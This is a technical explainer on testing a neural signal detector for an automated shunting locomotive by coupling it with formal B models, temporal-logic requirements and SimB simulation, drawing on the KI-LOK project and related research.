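# Testing Neural Detectors Together with Formal Requirements in Simulation

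## Detectors, requirements and simulation loops: the background

In a shunting yard, locomotives move wagons between tracks at low speed, and the driver watches for signals that permit or forbid the next move. Digitale Schiene Deutschland's *AutomatedTrain* (2025) describes a German project to automate this work. A driverless locomotive needs another way to see these signals, and the usual candidate is a detector, a neural network that reports which objects or signals are in a camera image.

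Detectors make mistakes, and whether a mistake matters depends on what the locomotive does next. Testing the detector alone leaves that out. Engineers can instead connect the real detector to a formal model of the train and the yard and run the two together in simulation. The model is a mathematical description of the system's states and the steps it may take. Engineers can then check each run against a requirement, a precisely stated property such as "the train never passes a stop signal".

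KI-LOK, a German research project that ran from 2021 to 2024, built a small system of this kind. *Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control to Validate AI-Based Train Systems* (Gruteser, Roßbach and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulation of a locomotive ordered to drive from a starting position through a small yard to a destination. At each step, the program picks an image that fits the train's position and the current state of the signals, and passes it to YOLOv8, a widely used object-detection network that the group had fine-tuned on shunting signals. After a detection, a controller (ordinary deterministic software) recomputes how far the train may go. Then either the train moves or something in the yard changes, and the next step begins with a new image.

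### What a detector outputs, and how it errs

For each object it finds, YOLOv8 returns a signal type as the class and a bounding box. The box is four numbers (x, y, w, h) that give the position, width and height of a rectangle, scaled to the size of the image. The box locates the signal in the image but does not show how far along the track it is.

The most important signals here are Sh0, which means stop, and Sh1 and Wn7, which allow the train to pass. They look alike because, as Roßbach and Leuschel (2023) point out in *Certified Control for Train Sign Classification*, all three contain two semicircles and differ only in orientation, which is about 0 degrees for Sh0, 45 for Sh1 and 90 for Wn7.

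A false positive occurs when the detector reports something that is absent or misidentifies something that is present. A false negative occurs when it misses an object or signal. If the detector reports a stop signal as Sh1, the same image contains both errors, because the Sh1 is a false positive and the unreported stop signal is a false negative.

*Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components* (Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia, 2017) defines false positives and false negatives for a simple classifier f that outputs 1 for "present" and 0 for "absent". On a test set of l images, each with a true label y, the false positives are the images where f(x) = 1 and y = 0, and the false negatives are those where f(x) = 0 and y = 1. The error rate is the sum of both counts divided by l. This gives each error the same weight, which is less suitable for a train than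 for a benchmark because missing a stop signal can cause a collision, while falsely detecting one delays the train.

Precision and recall are therefore more informative. Precision is the share of detections that are correct, and recall is the share of signals present that the detector finds. Roßbach and Leuschel pasted 43,638 signs into 28,283 images and ran three sizes of YOLOv8 on them. The small version produced 30,335 detections, 26,790 of them correct, for a precision of 0.88 and a recall of 0.61. The medium version had scored best on the group's ordinary test set but came last on the pasted images in both precision and recall. Even a score for the detector alone therefore depends heavily on the test images.

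These figures are poor for a safety system, but building a good detector was not the main aim. Leuschel, Gruteser and Roßbach (2024), in *Prüfverfahren für KI-basierte Komponenten im Eisenbahnbetrieb*, the university group's final report on KI-LOK, explain that they also wanted the network to make errors that they could try out their methods on.

### A formal model with one train and one signal

The controller is a more familiar kind of software. It works on a limited set of well-defined quantities, and railway engineers have decades of experience proving such programs correct. The KI-LOK group wrote its model in the B method, a formal language based on logic and set theory that Jean-Raymond Abrial introduced in the early 1990s. *A History of Formal Methods in Railways* (ter Beek, Fantechi and colleagues, 2026) describes the method's best-known use, the driverless Line 14 of the Paris metro.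 Its safety-critical software required more than 115,000 lines of B and 27,800 separate proof obligations, and the developers ran no unit tests on it because the proofs replaced them.

A toy model in the same style as the one in KI-LOK, but far smaller, shows the parts. Its state has three variables. The *position* of the train is far, near or past. The *signal* is stop or go. The *reading* is what the detector last reported: stop, go, nothing (it ran and found no signal), or not yet (it has not run). At the start, the train is far, the signal is at stop and the reading is "not yet". Four events can change the state.

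| Event | Enabled when | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| approach | position is far | position becomes near |
| clear | signal is stop | signal becomes go |
| read | position is near | reading becomes equal to signal |
| pass | position is near, and reading is go or nothing | position becomes past |

An event is "enabled" when its condition holds, and it can happen only then. *Pass* is enabled when the reading is "nothing", because a train with no signal in view has no reason to stop. The requirement is an invariant, a statement that must hold in every state the machine can reach. Here, the invariant is that the position is never "past" while the signal is at stop.

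Model checking is an automatic search for a state that breaks the invariant. *Tutorial First Model Checking* explains that ProB, the tool KI-LOK used, does this by systematically executing the machine's operations. The search starts from the initial state, tries every enabled event, repeats this from each new state, and stops when it finds a violation or no new states turn up. The toy machine has 3 × 2 × 4 = 24 conceivable states but can reach only 8, none of which breaks the invariant. Since the search has covered every reachable state, the result is a proof, but only for this machine, in which the detector is always right.

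We now add an event *miss*, which changes the reading to "nothing" when the position is near. The search then finds a counterexample, a run that violates the requirement, after three events: approach, miss, pass.

Even with a perfect detector, the train can pass a stop signal if the signal can change from go back to stop while the train is near. The model checker finds a sequence in which the signal clears, the train approaches, the detector reads the signal, the signal returns to stop, and the train passes it. The reading was correct when the detector made it but out of date by the time the train moved. Improving the detector would not fix this, because the fault is in the rule for moving.

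A person could find both violations by hand. The Rodin Handbook, the manual of a modelling tool for Event-B (a relative of the B method), teaches this with a traffic light for cars and pedestrians. Readers trigger enabled events one by one until one violates the invariant, then use ProB for the search because working by hand is slow.

The KI-LOK model also contains points (the movable rails at a junction), obstacles, derailers and several signals, and each of these multiplies the number of states. Leuschel and colleagues used temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events, to write the property they checked. Roughly, the property is that the train never reaches a dangerous situation if it drives forward only after correctly recognising all signals, points and obstacles and the course of the track. They could verify this only for reduced versions of the model, for instance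 with the signal positions known beforehand. The full model had too many states, so the group turned to simulation.

### Why nobody proves the detector correct

The "if" in that property assumes that everything the detector does is correct, as in the toy machine without the *miss* event. It would be convenient to prove that the detector never errs, because the assumption could then be dropped.

Dreossi and colleagues illustrate the size of this search with an RGB image of 1000 by 600 pixels. Each pixel has three colour values with 256 levels each, so there are 256^(1000×600×3) possible images, compared with 24 combinations for the toy machine. The number of possible images has more than 4.3 million digits.

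Size alone does not rule out a proof. A theorem about addition covers infinitely many numbers without checking each one, and some techniques reason about whole regions of a network's inputs at once, though Gruteser and colleagues consider these hard to scale to large networks. The more basic problem is that there is no agreed statement to prove. In the toy machine, "the reading equals the signal" is easy to write because the signal is a variable. For a photograph, somebody would have to define in terms of pixel values which images contain a stop signal. Leuschel and colleagues conclude that the correctness of obstacle detection has no formal mathematical description, and Dreossi and colleagues note the lack of consensus on what correctness means for a machine-learning component. Shunting signs are easier than obstacles because their shapes are simple.

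KI-LOK therefore treated the detector as a black box. Only its outputs enter the formal model, and evidence about its errors has to come from running it.

### One missed stop signal in two kinds of test

Take a photograph of an Sh0 signal in which YOLOv8 finds nothing.

An isolated test examines one part on fixed inputs. If the detector misses a sign, the tester compares the output with the label, records one false negative and goes on to the next image, which is the same whether or not the detector missed the sign. With 43,638 signs in the test set, one miss lowers recall by about 0.002 percentage points.

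In a coupled run, the detector's outputs drive the controller and so affect which images the detector receives next. In Gruteser and colleagues' simulation, a signal comes into view when the train is less than ten distance units away. If the detector misses the signal at that point, their program triggers no detection event in the formal model, so nothing new prompts the controller to stop and the train can keep moving. The next image shows the signal from nearer. If the detector finds it then, the train stops and the first miss has done no harm. If it keeps missing the signal until the train has passed, the run has violated the requirement, and no later image can change that.

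Detectors with the same recall in an isolated test can differ greatly in how often they miss a stop signal throughout an approach. A detector with a recall of 0.61 misses 39% of signals. If it has ten chances to detect a stop signal and its misses are independent, it will miss all ten about once in 12,000 approaches. If the misses share a cause, such as low sun behind the signal, the chance of missing all ten could be close to 39%.

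False positives also have different effects in a coupled run. A phantom stop signal slightly lowers precision in an isolated test, but in a coupled run the train may halt in front of it, so the camera never records the signals further down the track.

Research on self-driving cars makes the same distinction under other names. *When Autonomous Vehicle Meets V2X Cooperative Perception* (2025) calls the two phases offline and online testing. Offline testing measures accuracy on a test dataset, while online testing runs the perception system in a driving simulator to check for collisions or cars leaving the road. Others call the phases "open-loop" and "closed-loop" testing. A practitioner quoted in *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing* (2025) complained that open-loop testing "lacks feedback", which makes it hard to measure how perception errors affect later modules. Nearly 30% of the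 study's participants stressed a lack of dynamic simulation.

Dreossi and colleagues study an automatic emergency braking system with the same loop structure. A detector checks camera images for obstacles, a controller sets the brakes based on the car's speed and its distance to the obstacle, and the car's motion changes the next image. Their example requirement is that the car always stays more than 5 metres from the obstacle.

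Isolated tests are still useful because they take few resources and need no simulated world, but a coupled run is only as informative as the images and movements the simulator supplies. Gruteser and colleagues took these from videos of the track, and they note that they have not yet simulated real train rides.

Chance also enters a coupled run at several points. In the KI-LOK simulation, the program draws each image at random from those that fit the situation, and each step brings a change in the yard with a probability of 25% or a movement of the train with a probability of 75%. A single run can therefore end well or badly by luck, so Monte Carlo simulation repeats the run many times and counts how often an event occurs. Gruteser and colleagues made 500 runs for each configuration they compared, and ended a run when a dangerous situation arose or the train could go no further. If a fraction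 p of N independent runs ends in danger, p estimates the probability of danger per run with a standard error of √(p(1−p)/N), which is at most about 2.2 percentage points for 500 runs. That is precise enough to compare two designs but not much use for rare accidents, because 500 runs without an accident are still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of about 0.6% per run. ter Beek and colleagues name rare events as a remaining difficulty for simulation-based verification in general.

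KI-LOK added two safeguards, a checker and a safety shield, to the simulation loop. The checker is a separate program that accepts or rejects each detection while the system runs. The safety shield is a rule, derived from the formal model, that blocks unsafe control actions such as driving through a detected stop signal.

With the detector, the controller and the simulated yard, that makes five parts, and it is no longer obvious how an error in one affects the others. Which parts provide input to which, and what keeps the camera image synchronized with the state of the formal model? Which failures appear only when the parts are combined, even though each looks acceptable alone? If a run ends with the train past a stop signal, does that prove a fault in the detector, in another part, or only in the simulation?

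## Stating requirements for a system that relies on a detector

A run in which the train passes a stop signal counts as a failure only because someone specified beforehand that the train must not do this. Specifying what the detector must do is harder, because nobody has defined in terms of pixel values which images contain a stop signal.

*CAMUS* (Girard-Satabin, Chihani and colleagues, 2019) starts from the rule that a self-driving car must not run over pedestrians and splits it into two parts: the car detects all pedestrians, and it avoids all the pedestrians it detects. Avoidance can be stated in terms of positions and speeds, which are numbers. Detection is harder to state because pedestrians, like stop signals, have no definition in pixels. A program that could identify every image containing a pedestrian and locate the pedestrians without mistakes would itself be the perfect detector,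 so stating the detection requirement is as hard as meeting it.

A system can use a neural network and still have formally stated requirements. Girard-Satabin and colleagues give the example of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, for which researchers built a neural network and proved several safety properties. The network's inputs are quantities such as the position of an intruding aircraft, so a safety property is a set of inequalities between numbers.

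Researchers have also proved one kind of property for image networks, called local robustness, which means that every image differing from a given image x₀ by at most a small amount ε receives the same class as x₀. This property can be stated without defining a pedestrian, but proving it shows little about whether the network detects pedestrians. A network that misses the pedestrian in x₀ can still be robust if it misses the same pedestrian in all the neighbouring images.

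Engineers can avoid the problem by stating the requirement in one of three ways. They can state it for the whole system, in terms of positions and collisions. They can require only that a sequence of detections be consistent, for instance that an object detected in one frame is also detected in the next. Or they can state the requirement in terms of the simulator settings that determine what each image contains.

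### Invariants, and what they assume about the detector

For a state machine in the B method, the requirement on the whole system is an invariant. The toy machine's invariant was that the position is never "past" while the signal is at stop. This works only if the signal never returns to stop. On a real railway, the signal returns to stop after a train has properly passed it, so the invariant fails although nothing went wrong. It fails because an invariant describes a single state, while passing a signal is a step from one state to the next.

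A common remedy is to add a variable that remembers the bad step. Here it is called *overrun* and starts as FALSE:

```
INVARIANT  overrun = FALSE

pass =
  SELECT  position = near & reading : {go, nothing}
  THEN    position := past || overrun := bool(signal = stop)
  END
```

The line after SELECT is the event condition, which enables *pass*. The colon means "is one of", and the two bars mean that both changes happen together. The expression bool(signal = stop) is TRUE if the signal is at stop at that moment.

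To prove an invariant, one shows that it holds at the start and that every event preserves it. For *pass*, this means showing that the signal is at go whenever the event condition holds. The condition alone does not guarantee this, because it mentions the reading and not the signal. The proof needs a second invariant to connect them:

```
reading : {go, nothing} => signal = go
```

In words, whenever the detector has reported "go" or found nothing, the signal is at go. The original toy machine satisfies this invariant. Adding the *miss* event breaks it, and so does letting the signal return to stop after the reading. The attempted proof therefore gives the exact requirement on the detector, which is weaker than perfect accuracy. A detector that mistakes go for stop delays the train but still satisfies the invariant.

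The requirement has to refer to the signal's actual state, not the detector's reading. If it said only that the train never passes a signal that the detector has reported as stop, a train whose detector never reported stop would satisfy it on every run. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) makes the same choice in a requirement that uses the predicate pedestrian(x), which is true if x is actually a pedestrian, regardless of the perception component's output. The actual state is available in simulation because the program that runs the yard stores it for every signal.

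### Signal Temporal Logic and the robustness value

An invariant is either true or false, and the toy machine knows only "far", "near" and "past". Signal Temporal Logic (STL), which Oded Maler and Dejan Nickovic introduced in 2004, handles quantities that vary over time, such as distance and speed. Dreossi and colleagues use it for their emergency braking system. An STL formula φ describes a trace, the record of these quantities over one run, and has one of four forms:

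φ ::= p(x) > 0 | ¬φ | φ₁ ∧ φ₂ | φ₁ U[a,b] φ₂

The basic form, p(x) > 0, compares a function of the recorded quantities with zero. The symbols ¬ and ∧ mean "not" and "and". The formula φ₁ U[a,b] φ₂, read "φ₁ until φ₂", holds at time t if φ₂ holds at some time t′ between t+a and t+b, and φ₁ holds from t to t′. F[a,b] φ, "φ holds at some time in the interval", is short for true U[a,b] φ. G[a,b] φ, "φ holds throughout the interval", is short for ¬F[a,b] ¬φ. Without an interval, F and G refer to the rest of the run.

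The robustness value ρ says by how much a run satisfies a formula (positive) or violates it (negative). It follows the structure of the formula:

- ρ(p(x) > 0, t) = p(x(t))
- ρ(¬φ, t) = −ρ(φ, t)
- ρ(φ₁ ∧ φ₂, t) = min(ρ(φ₁, t), ρ(φ₂, t))
- ρ(φ₁ U[a,b] φ₂, t) = the maximum, over t′ from t+a to t+b, of min(ρ(φ₂, t′), the lowest ρ(φ₁, t″) for t″ from t to t′)

G therefore takes the lowest value in its interval, and F takes the highest. Let d be the distance in metres from the front of the train to a stop signal, counted as negative once the train has passed the signal. The requirement "distance always above zero" is written G(d > 0), and its value for a run is the lowest d in that run.

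| Time (s) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Value of G(d > 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| d in run A | 20 | 12 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| d in run B | 20 | 12 | 5 | −1 | −6 | −6 |

Run A satisfies the requirement with 2 metres to spare, and run B violates it by 6 metres. If the train had to keep more than 5 metres away, as the car must in the braking example, the formula would be G(d − 5 > 0). The values of d − 5 in run A would be 15, 7, 1, −3 and −3, so the run would fail with a robustness value of −3.

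Because the value shows how close a run came to failing, a search program can look for failures by trying to lower it. However, the size of the value depends on the units used. Suppose the requirement also includes a speed limit of 7 metres per second, and at the worst moment the train is 2 metres from the signal and moving at 6 metres per second. The margins are 2 for distance and 1 for speed, so the value is 1. If the engineer enters speeds in kilometres per hour, the speed margin becomes 3.6 and the value becomes 2. The verdict stays the same, but the search now has different information for choosing what to try next. A value of exactly zero does not show whether the requirement was met, because the formula and its negation then both have the value zero.

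### Requirements on sequences of detections

STL works with a fixed list of quantities, but a detector may return four boxes for one frame and none for the next. A formula about detections therefore needs a way to refer to every object in a frame. Dokhanchi and colleagues developed Timed Quality Temporal Logic (TQTL), which adds this. According to *PerceMon* (2021), which describes a monitor for such formulas, TQTL can refer to each object's class, confidence and tracking identifier, a number that a tracking program gives to the same object across frames. It also has a "freeze" operator, which stores the time of the current frame so that a later part of the formula can measure the time elapsed since then.

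*Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues, 2022) extends TQTL to Spatio-Temporal Perception Logic (STPL). STPL treats each bounding box as a set of points, so formulas can include overlaps and areas. One example requirement is that each detected car's box overlaps itself for at least three frames and by at least 10% of its area, which rules out cars that jump across the image. Checking an arbitrary STPL formula against a recording is PSPACE-hard, so in practice the time needed can become impractical as formulas grow more complex. The paper also identifies a restricted class of formulas that a program can check in polynomial time.

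One of their formulas states that a newly detected object must not vanish straight away:

□ ∀id₁@x. ( (⊙ ∀id₃. id₁ ≠ id₃) ⇒ □ ( (τ − x ≤ 1 ∧ 𝓕 − x ≤ 2) ⇒ ∃id₂. id₁ = id₂ ) )

□ means "always" (like G in STL), ⊙ means "in the previous frame, if there was one", and τ and 𝓕 are the current time and frame number. The formula applies to every object id₁ in every frame, with x as the moment of that frame. It requires that if no object in the previous frame had the same identifier, then every frame from x onward that is at most one second and at most two frames after x contains an object with that identifier.

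Hekmatnejad and colleagues checked this on the output of SqueezeDet, a detection network for driving scenes, for six frames from KITTI, a public collection of driving recordings. The frames are 0.04 seconds apart. The output violates the formula at once because it includes object 4, a pedestrian on the right, in the first frame but not in the second.

The box coordinates suggest a less alarming explanation. In the second frame, a pedestrian box numbered 3 covers about 82% of the area where object 4 had been. The detector probably saw the same person again, and only the identifier changed. Hekmatnejad and colleagues assigned the identifiers by hand and note that some objects are not tracked correctly. The detection that did disappear is object 3 in the first frame, which was labeled a pedestrian. Its box lay entirely inside a cyclist's box, so it may well have been a second detection of the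 cyclist. The group also describes a way to match objects by class and overlapping boxes instead of by identifiers. In these two frames, that method would not flag the pedestrian on the right, but it would flag the disappearance of the duplicate.

The same output breaks a rule that an object must keep its assigned class. SqueezeDet labels object 2 a cyclist in the first two frames, a pedestrian in the third and a cyclist again in the fourth. Hekmatnejad and colleagues connect this kind of error to the 2018 accident in Tempe, Arizona, in which an Uber test car hit a pedestrian. The car's sensors had detected the pedestrian, but its perception system kept changing the class it assigned, so the car could not predict where the pedestrian was going.

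In *Specifying and Evaluating Quality Metrics for Vision-based Perception Systems*, Balakrishnan, Puranic and colleagues used TQTL to compare SqueezeDet with YOLO, the family of detectors that includes KI-LOK's YOLOv8. USC Viterbi, the engineering school of several of the researchers, reported in 2019 that the most common violations were missed and misclassified objects, and that phantom objects were also common. In one case the system mistook a cyclist seen from behind for a pedestrian because the tyre looked like a thin vertical line. Nobody had to label the videos, because the formulas compare the detector's outputs with one another rather than with ground truth.

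This also means that a detector can satisfy both rules above and still be wrong. A detector that reports a stop signal as Sh1 in every frame of an approach is consistent, and so is one that never detects the signal. A good detector can also violate the rule about vanishing objects when an object first comes into view just before leaving the image. In practice, such a rule needs exceptions for objects at the edge of the image and for objects that disappear behind others.

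It also needs some tolerance. *Spatio Temporal Logics for Analyzing and Querying Perception Systems*, a project summary, gives a softer rule: if the detector reports a cyclist with a probability above 0.7, it should still report a cyclist with a probability above 0.6 in the next five frames. This would be a reasonable consistency check for the train with "Sh0" in place of "cyclist", though the numbers would have to come from the train's speed and frame rate.

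### Defining images through the simulator

The framework that Girard-Satabin and colleagues call CAMUS makes the truth part of the requirement. A simulator is a function g that turns a list of settings s into an image g(s). For a car, the settings might include the number and positions of pedestrians, the road and the weather. The perception program p receives only the image and has to recover the settings. The requirement is:

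p(g(s)) = s for every s in S

where S is the set of all settings that the simulator accepts. A pedestrian is then whatever the simulator draws when the settings call for one. Since small errors in position rarely matter, a weaker version allows a tolerance ε:

‖s − p(g(s))‖ ≤ ε for every s in S

Engineers can leave out settings irrelevant to driving, such as decoration. They can also separately verify the part that chooses the car's actions. They could then reuse a proof about p in countries with different traffic rules and would have to change only the proof about the actions.

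For the shunting locomotive, the settings could be the type of signal, its distance and the direction of the sun, and p would have to return the type exactly. Roßbach and Leuschel used a simpler form of this idea. They had a program paste signs into photographs, so the label of each pasted sign was certain.

No detector can satisfy the requirement for every scene, however. If a wagon completely hides the signal, the settings "stop" and "go" produce the same image, so p gives the same answer for both, and one of the answers is wrong. With a tolerance of ε, any two settings that produce the same image must lie within 2ε of each other, or p fails on at least one of them. The requirement therefore has to exclude scenes in which the signal is not visible, and somebody has to decide what "visible" means. Hekmatnejad and colleagues similarly ask whether a car's classifier must recognise every object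 within range of the lidar (a laser distance sensor) or every object at least x pixels across. In the KI-LOK simulation, Gruteser and colleagues chose the limit of ten distance units freely.

In 2019, CAMUS was still at an early stage as a method of proof. Its tool, ONNX2SMT, translates a neural network into logical formulas that an automatic solver can process. The simulator would also have to be translated, which Girard-Satabin and colleagues leave to future work. Their test case uses small black-and-white images in which each white pixel is an obstacle, and the network must output "change direction" exactly when the lower half contains a white pixel. The paper leaves the results to a later version. Even a successful proof would do little to resolve the original difficulty, because a formula can define an obstacle directly in these images. A proof for a realistic simulator would cover only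 the images that the simulator can produce.

The same idea can be applied to coupled runs without any proof. An oracle is the rule that decides from a finished run whether the system violated a requirement. It can take its facts from the simulator's settings, which give the true state of each scene.

### Requirements that give the wrong verdict

A formula can be mathematically exact and still not capture what its author meant. Suppose the train never leaves its starting position, 20 metres from the stop signal. It satisfies G(d > 0) with a robustness value of 20, ten times the value of run A, in which the train drove up to the signal and stopped correctly. Any requirement that only prohibits things has this defect. Gruteser and colleagues therefore also measured how far the train travelled, since "not driving at all would be 100 % safe, but not useful". Their experiments produced a similar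 case, which a later section describes.

Adding "the train must arrive within ten minutes" would go too far, because the signal may stay at stop for that long. "If the signal shows go, the train passes it within 60 seconds" is better, but fails if the signal returns to stop after five seconds, when the train may no longer pass. A version that avoids both problems is

G( G[0,60] go → F[0,60] passed )

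where "go" and "passed" stand for comparisons on recorded quantities. If the signal stays at go for a full minute, the train must have passed it by the end of that minute. A parked train violates this as soon as the signal has shown go for long enough.

A requirement on detections can be too strict, because the whole system may meet its requirements even when the detector makes a mistake. Suppose the detector misses a stop signal that applies only to the neighbouring track. This false negative would violate any rule that the detector must find every visible signal, but it does not endanger the train. *Evaluation Metrics for Object Detection for Autonomous Systems* handles such cases with metrics that depend on how the vehicle plans its movements and on its distance from the object. In an example with a car and a pedestrian, the paper uses these metrics to compute the probability that the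 car meets its safety requirements.

Whether a missed detection is harmless depends on the rest of the system. If the detector finds a stop signal only at 40 metres, a locomotive on its own may stop in time, but the same locomotive pulling heavy wagons may not. An engineer who drops the requirement on the detector because all runs ended safely may need it again when the train changes. It makes sense to use the requirement on the whole system to decide whether the system passes, and the requirement on detections to find weaknesses that have not yet caused an accident.

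Even if the requirement is right, the oracle can be wrong because it may measure a proxy, a quantity that usually correlates with the one that matters. The best evidence concerns robot tasks, not detectors. In *Phantom Success, Silent Failure*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) audited RoboTwin 2.0, RoboCasa365 and RoboDojo, three collections of simulated tasks in which robots handle objects. Each task comes with an instruction and an oracle, which is a hand-written rule for deciding whether the robot has carried out the instruction.

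For each of 142 tasks, a language model read the instruction and the rule's code and proposed four situations in which the two might disagree, 568 in all. It then built these situations in the simulator and ran the original rule on them. In 183 cases the rule gave the verdict that the model had predicted. A second model, which was given rendered pictures but not the code, rejected about two-thirds of these. After duplicates were removed, 61 defects in 49 tasks remained, and two human annotators confirmed all of them. In 40 the rule accepted a task that the robot had not completed, and in the other 21 it rejected a task that the robot had completed.

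Proxies caused 16 of the 61 defects. In one task the robot must place an object on a stand, and the rule checks that the object is horizontally close to the stand and that the gripper has received the command to open. In the audit, the simulated robot held a computer mouse 21 centimetres above the stand. The rule reported success as soon as the gripper received the command, while its fingers were still closed around the mouse. Proxies also caused rules to report failure when the robot had succeeded, for instance when it had grasped an object properly but the command value did not reach a threshold.

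Song and colleagues then repaired the rules and applied both versions to the same recorded runs of existing robot-control programs. The verdict changed in up to 9.1% of a program's runs. The ranking of the programs stayed the same in all three collections, so the faulty rules still identified the best program. The effect on single tasks could be large. One program's success rate at ringing a bell fell from 95% to 20%, because its gripper often stopped above the bell without touching it. A safety requirement is more like the single task than the ranking, because it concerns whether a particular train passed a particular signal.

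Some of the faulty rules had passed an earlier test. RoboTwin 2.0, for example, keeps a scenario only if a scripted expert completes it and the rule accepts the result. But the expert always finishes the job, so it never produces the half-finished states in which the rule is wrong.

An oracle for the train could have the same fault. Suppose it records "stopped at the signal" when the controller commands full braking. With a careful scripted driver on dry rails, the command and the stop always occur together, so the oracle looks correct. To expose the error, the tester has to construct a run in which the train slides past the signal despite the command.

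## Connecting a real detector to a formal model, step by step

In KI-LOK's simulation, an oracle can read the true state of the yard from the formal model, which stores the aspect of each signal (stop or go) and the controller's rules for how far the train may drive. YOLOv8 and the checker run outside the model as ordinary programs. A connecting program therefore has to translate the detector's output into events that the model can execute. It also has to supply the detector with pictures that agree with the model's state, which is much harder.

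Gruteser and colleagues started from a model that did not need images. It had separate events for correct and incorrect detections, and the simulation chose among them using probabilities the group had set by hand. Their 2024 demonstrator keeps these events but uses the output of YOLOv8 to determine which one occurs.

### One cycle of the train demonstrator

In pseudocode, the demonstrator works as follows:

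```
repeat
    # 1. Choose a picture that fits the model
    if the next signal is less than 10 units away
        image := random picture showing that signal's aspect
    else
        image := random picture without a signal

    # 2. Run the detector and report to the model
    result := YOLOv8(image)
    if result is a signal, and the checker (if used) accepts it
        if VIS_DetectCorrectSignal is enabled for result
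            execute VIS_DetectCorrectSignal
        else if result is a stop signal
            execute VIS_DetectWrongStopSignal
        else
            execute VIS_DetectWrongPermissionSignal
        controller recomputes how far the train may go

    # 3. Change the yard or move the train
    with probability 0.25
        change something in the yard, such as a signal
    otherwise
        move the train forwards and update the controller
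until the train is in danger or can go no further
```

The connecting program checks whether the model currently enables *VIS_DetectCorrectSignal* for the reported signal. The event's condition therefore determines whether a detection is correct, and the program doesn't need its own record of the correct answers. If YOLOv8 misclassifies a stop signal as Sh1, the result is *VIS_DetectWrongPermissionSignal*. If it reports a stop signal on an empty stretch of track, the result is *VIS_DetectWrongStopSignal*.

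A missed or rejected signal leaves no event in the trace, so anyone looking for misses has to work out from the train's position which signals were in view.

A real controller cannot tell a correct detection of Sh1 from an incorrect one, so the events with "correct" and "wrong" in their names must have the same effect on how far it lets the train go. If the controller's rules depended on the difference, the simulated train would be safer than any real one.

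Here are two cycles with invented numbers. The train moves 2 units at a time, the signal stands at position 40, and the model records every detected signal as 5 units ahead of the train.

| | Cycle 1 | Cycle 2 |
|---|---|---|
| State at the start | train at 31, signal at stop | train at 33, signal at stop |
| Picture | a photograph of a stop signal | another photograph of a stop signal |
| YOLOv8 | reports Sh0 | reports Sh0 |
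| Checker | rejects the detection | accepts the detection |
| Model event | none | *VIS_DetectCorrectSignal* |
| Controller | limit stays as it was | train may go no further than 38 |
| Random draw | train moves | yard changes |
| State at the end | train at 33, signal at stop | train at 33, signal at go |

In cycle 1 the detector was right, but the false rejection had the same effect as a miss, and the train moved closer to the signal without a new limit. In cycle 2 the detection reached the controller, but the signal then changed to go, which made the controller's record outdated. In the next cycle, a picture of a permission signal is drawn, so the detector may correct the record. The outdated record only delays the train here, unlike in the toy machine, where the signal returned to stop.

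### SimB: scheduling events and letting another program choose them

The B method specifies which events can happen in a state, but not when they happen or how likely each one is. *Simulation and Code Generation for Validation and Verification of Formal B Models* (Vu, 2025), a doctoral thesis from the same Düsseldorf group, adds timing and probabilities with SimB, a simulator built on ProB. SimB leaves the model unchanged and reads a separate file of "activations". A direct activation executes a named event after a delay and can trigger further activations. A probabilistic choice picks one of several activations at random.

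The last step of the train's cycle could look like this in SimB's notation, with invented event names and delays in milliseconds:

```
{"id": "next",   "chooseActivation": {"change": "0.25", "move": "0.75"}}
{"id": "change", "execute": "switch_signal", "after": 1000, "activating": "next"}
{"id": "move",   "execute": "move_train",    "after": 1000, "activating": "next"}
```

Each time *next* runs, it chooses *change* or *move* at random, according to their probabilities. The chosen event happens a second later and triggers *next* again. In Vu's thesis, the probabilities have to sum to 1. According to the simulator's current manual, ProB's *SimB*, they are weights, so 1 and 3 would have the same effect as 0.25 and 0.75.

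SimB keeps a table of scheduled events. It moves the clock forward to the earliest one, executes it if the model enables it, adds the activations it triggers to the table, and repeats. This allows several processes to run side by side. Vu gives the example of two clocks, one ticking every 1,000 milliseconds and the other every 300. SimB executes ticks at 300, 600, 900, 1,000 and 1,200 milliseconds, so the waits before each tick are 300, 300, 300, 100 and 200 milliseconds. SimB observes these waits in a real-time simulation and skips them in a Monte Carlo simulation, though with a real detector, YOLOv8 still needs time to process each picture.

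If a scheduled event is disabled when it is due, SimB by default drops it, along with everything it would have triggered, and reports no error. In the listing above, suppose the train has reached its limit in front of a stop signal, so *move_train* is disabled. The first time SimB selects *move*, the chain ends, and the signal never changes to go. The train appears to wait forever, but the cause is the simulation file. The manual describes one setting that reports an error in this case and another that continues the chain anyway.

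A file of activations cannot run a neural network. SimB therefore also accepts a Python program in place of the file and exchanges five messages with it at each step:

1. ProB sends the list of enabled events.
2. The program returns the name of the event it has chosen.
3. It returns the time until that event takes place.
4. It returns a description of the state after the event.
5. It returns whether the simulation is over.

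Vu built this interface for a program that had learned by trial and error to drive a car on a simulated highway. The model's event conditions restrict the program's choices. For instance, they disable the event *FASTER* if another vehicle is less than 40 metres ahead. Gruteser and colleagues use the same interface for YOLOv8, which does not choose actions but determines which detection event the program sends.

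The two uses differ in where the true state comes from. In the highway case, a separate driving simulator computes the positions and speeds of all vehicles, and ProB copies them into the model. ProB also checks that the chosen event allows the new state. After *FASTER*, for example, the car's speed may not have dropped by more than 0.05 metres per second, unless it has crashed. In the train demonstrator, the true state comes from the model, and the program has to find a picture that matches it.

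### Pictures that agree with the model

A picture matches the model's state if everything in it that could affect the train agrees with the corresponding variable. For signals, at least the aspect and distance must agree. In the full KI-LOK model, the points, derailers and obstacles must agree too.

Suppose someone has filed a photograph of Sh1 among the stop signals. The model's signal is at stop, the program picks this photograph, and YOLOv8 correctly reports Sh1. The program then executes *VIS_DetectWrongPermissionSignal*, and the train may drive past the signal. The trace shows a dangerous detector error that never happened. If 1% of the photographs in the stop collection are misfiled in this way, a perfect detector will appear to misread 1% of stop signals. Misfiling can also hide a real error. If the detector misreads this photograph as Sh0, the trace shows a correct detection.

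The photograph can also show something the model leaves out. If it shows a second signal on a neighbouring track, but the model has only one signal at that location, a correct detection of the second signal may count as wrong.

Ideally, engineers would generate each picture from the model's state, but Vu notes that current tools cannot do this. Engineers have to get their pictures from other sources, each of which fails to match the model in a different way.

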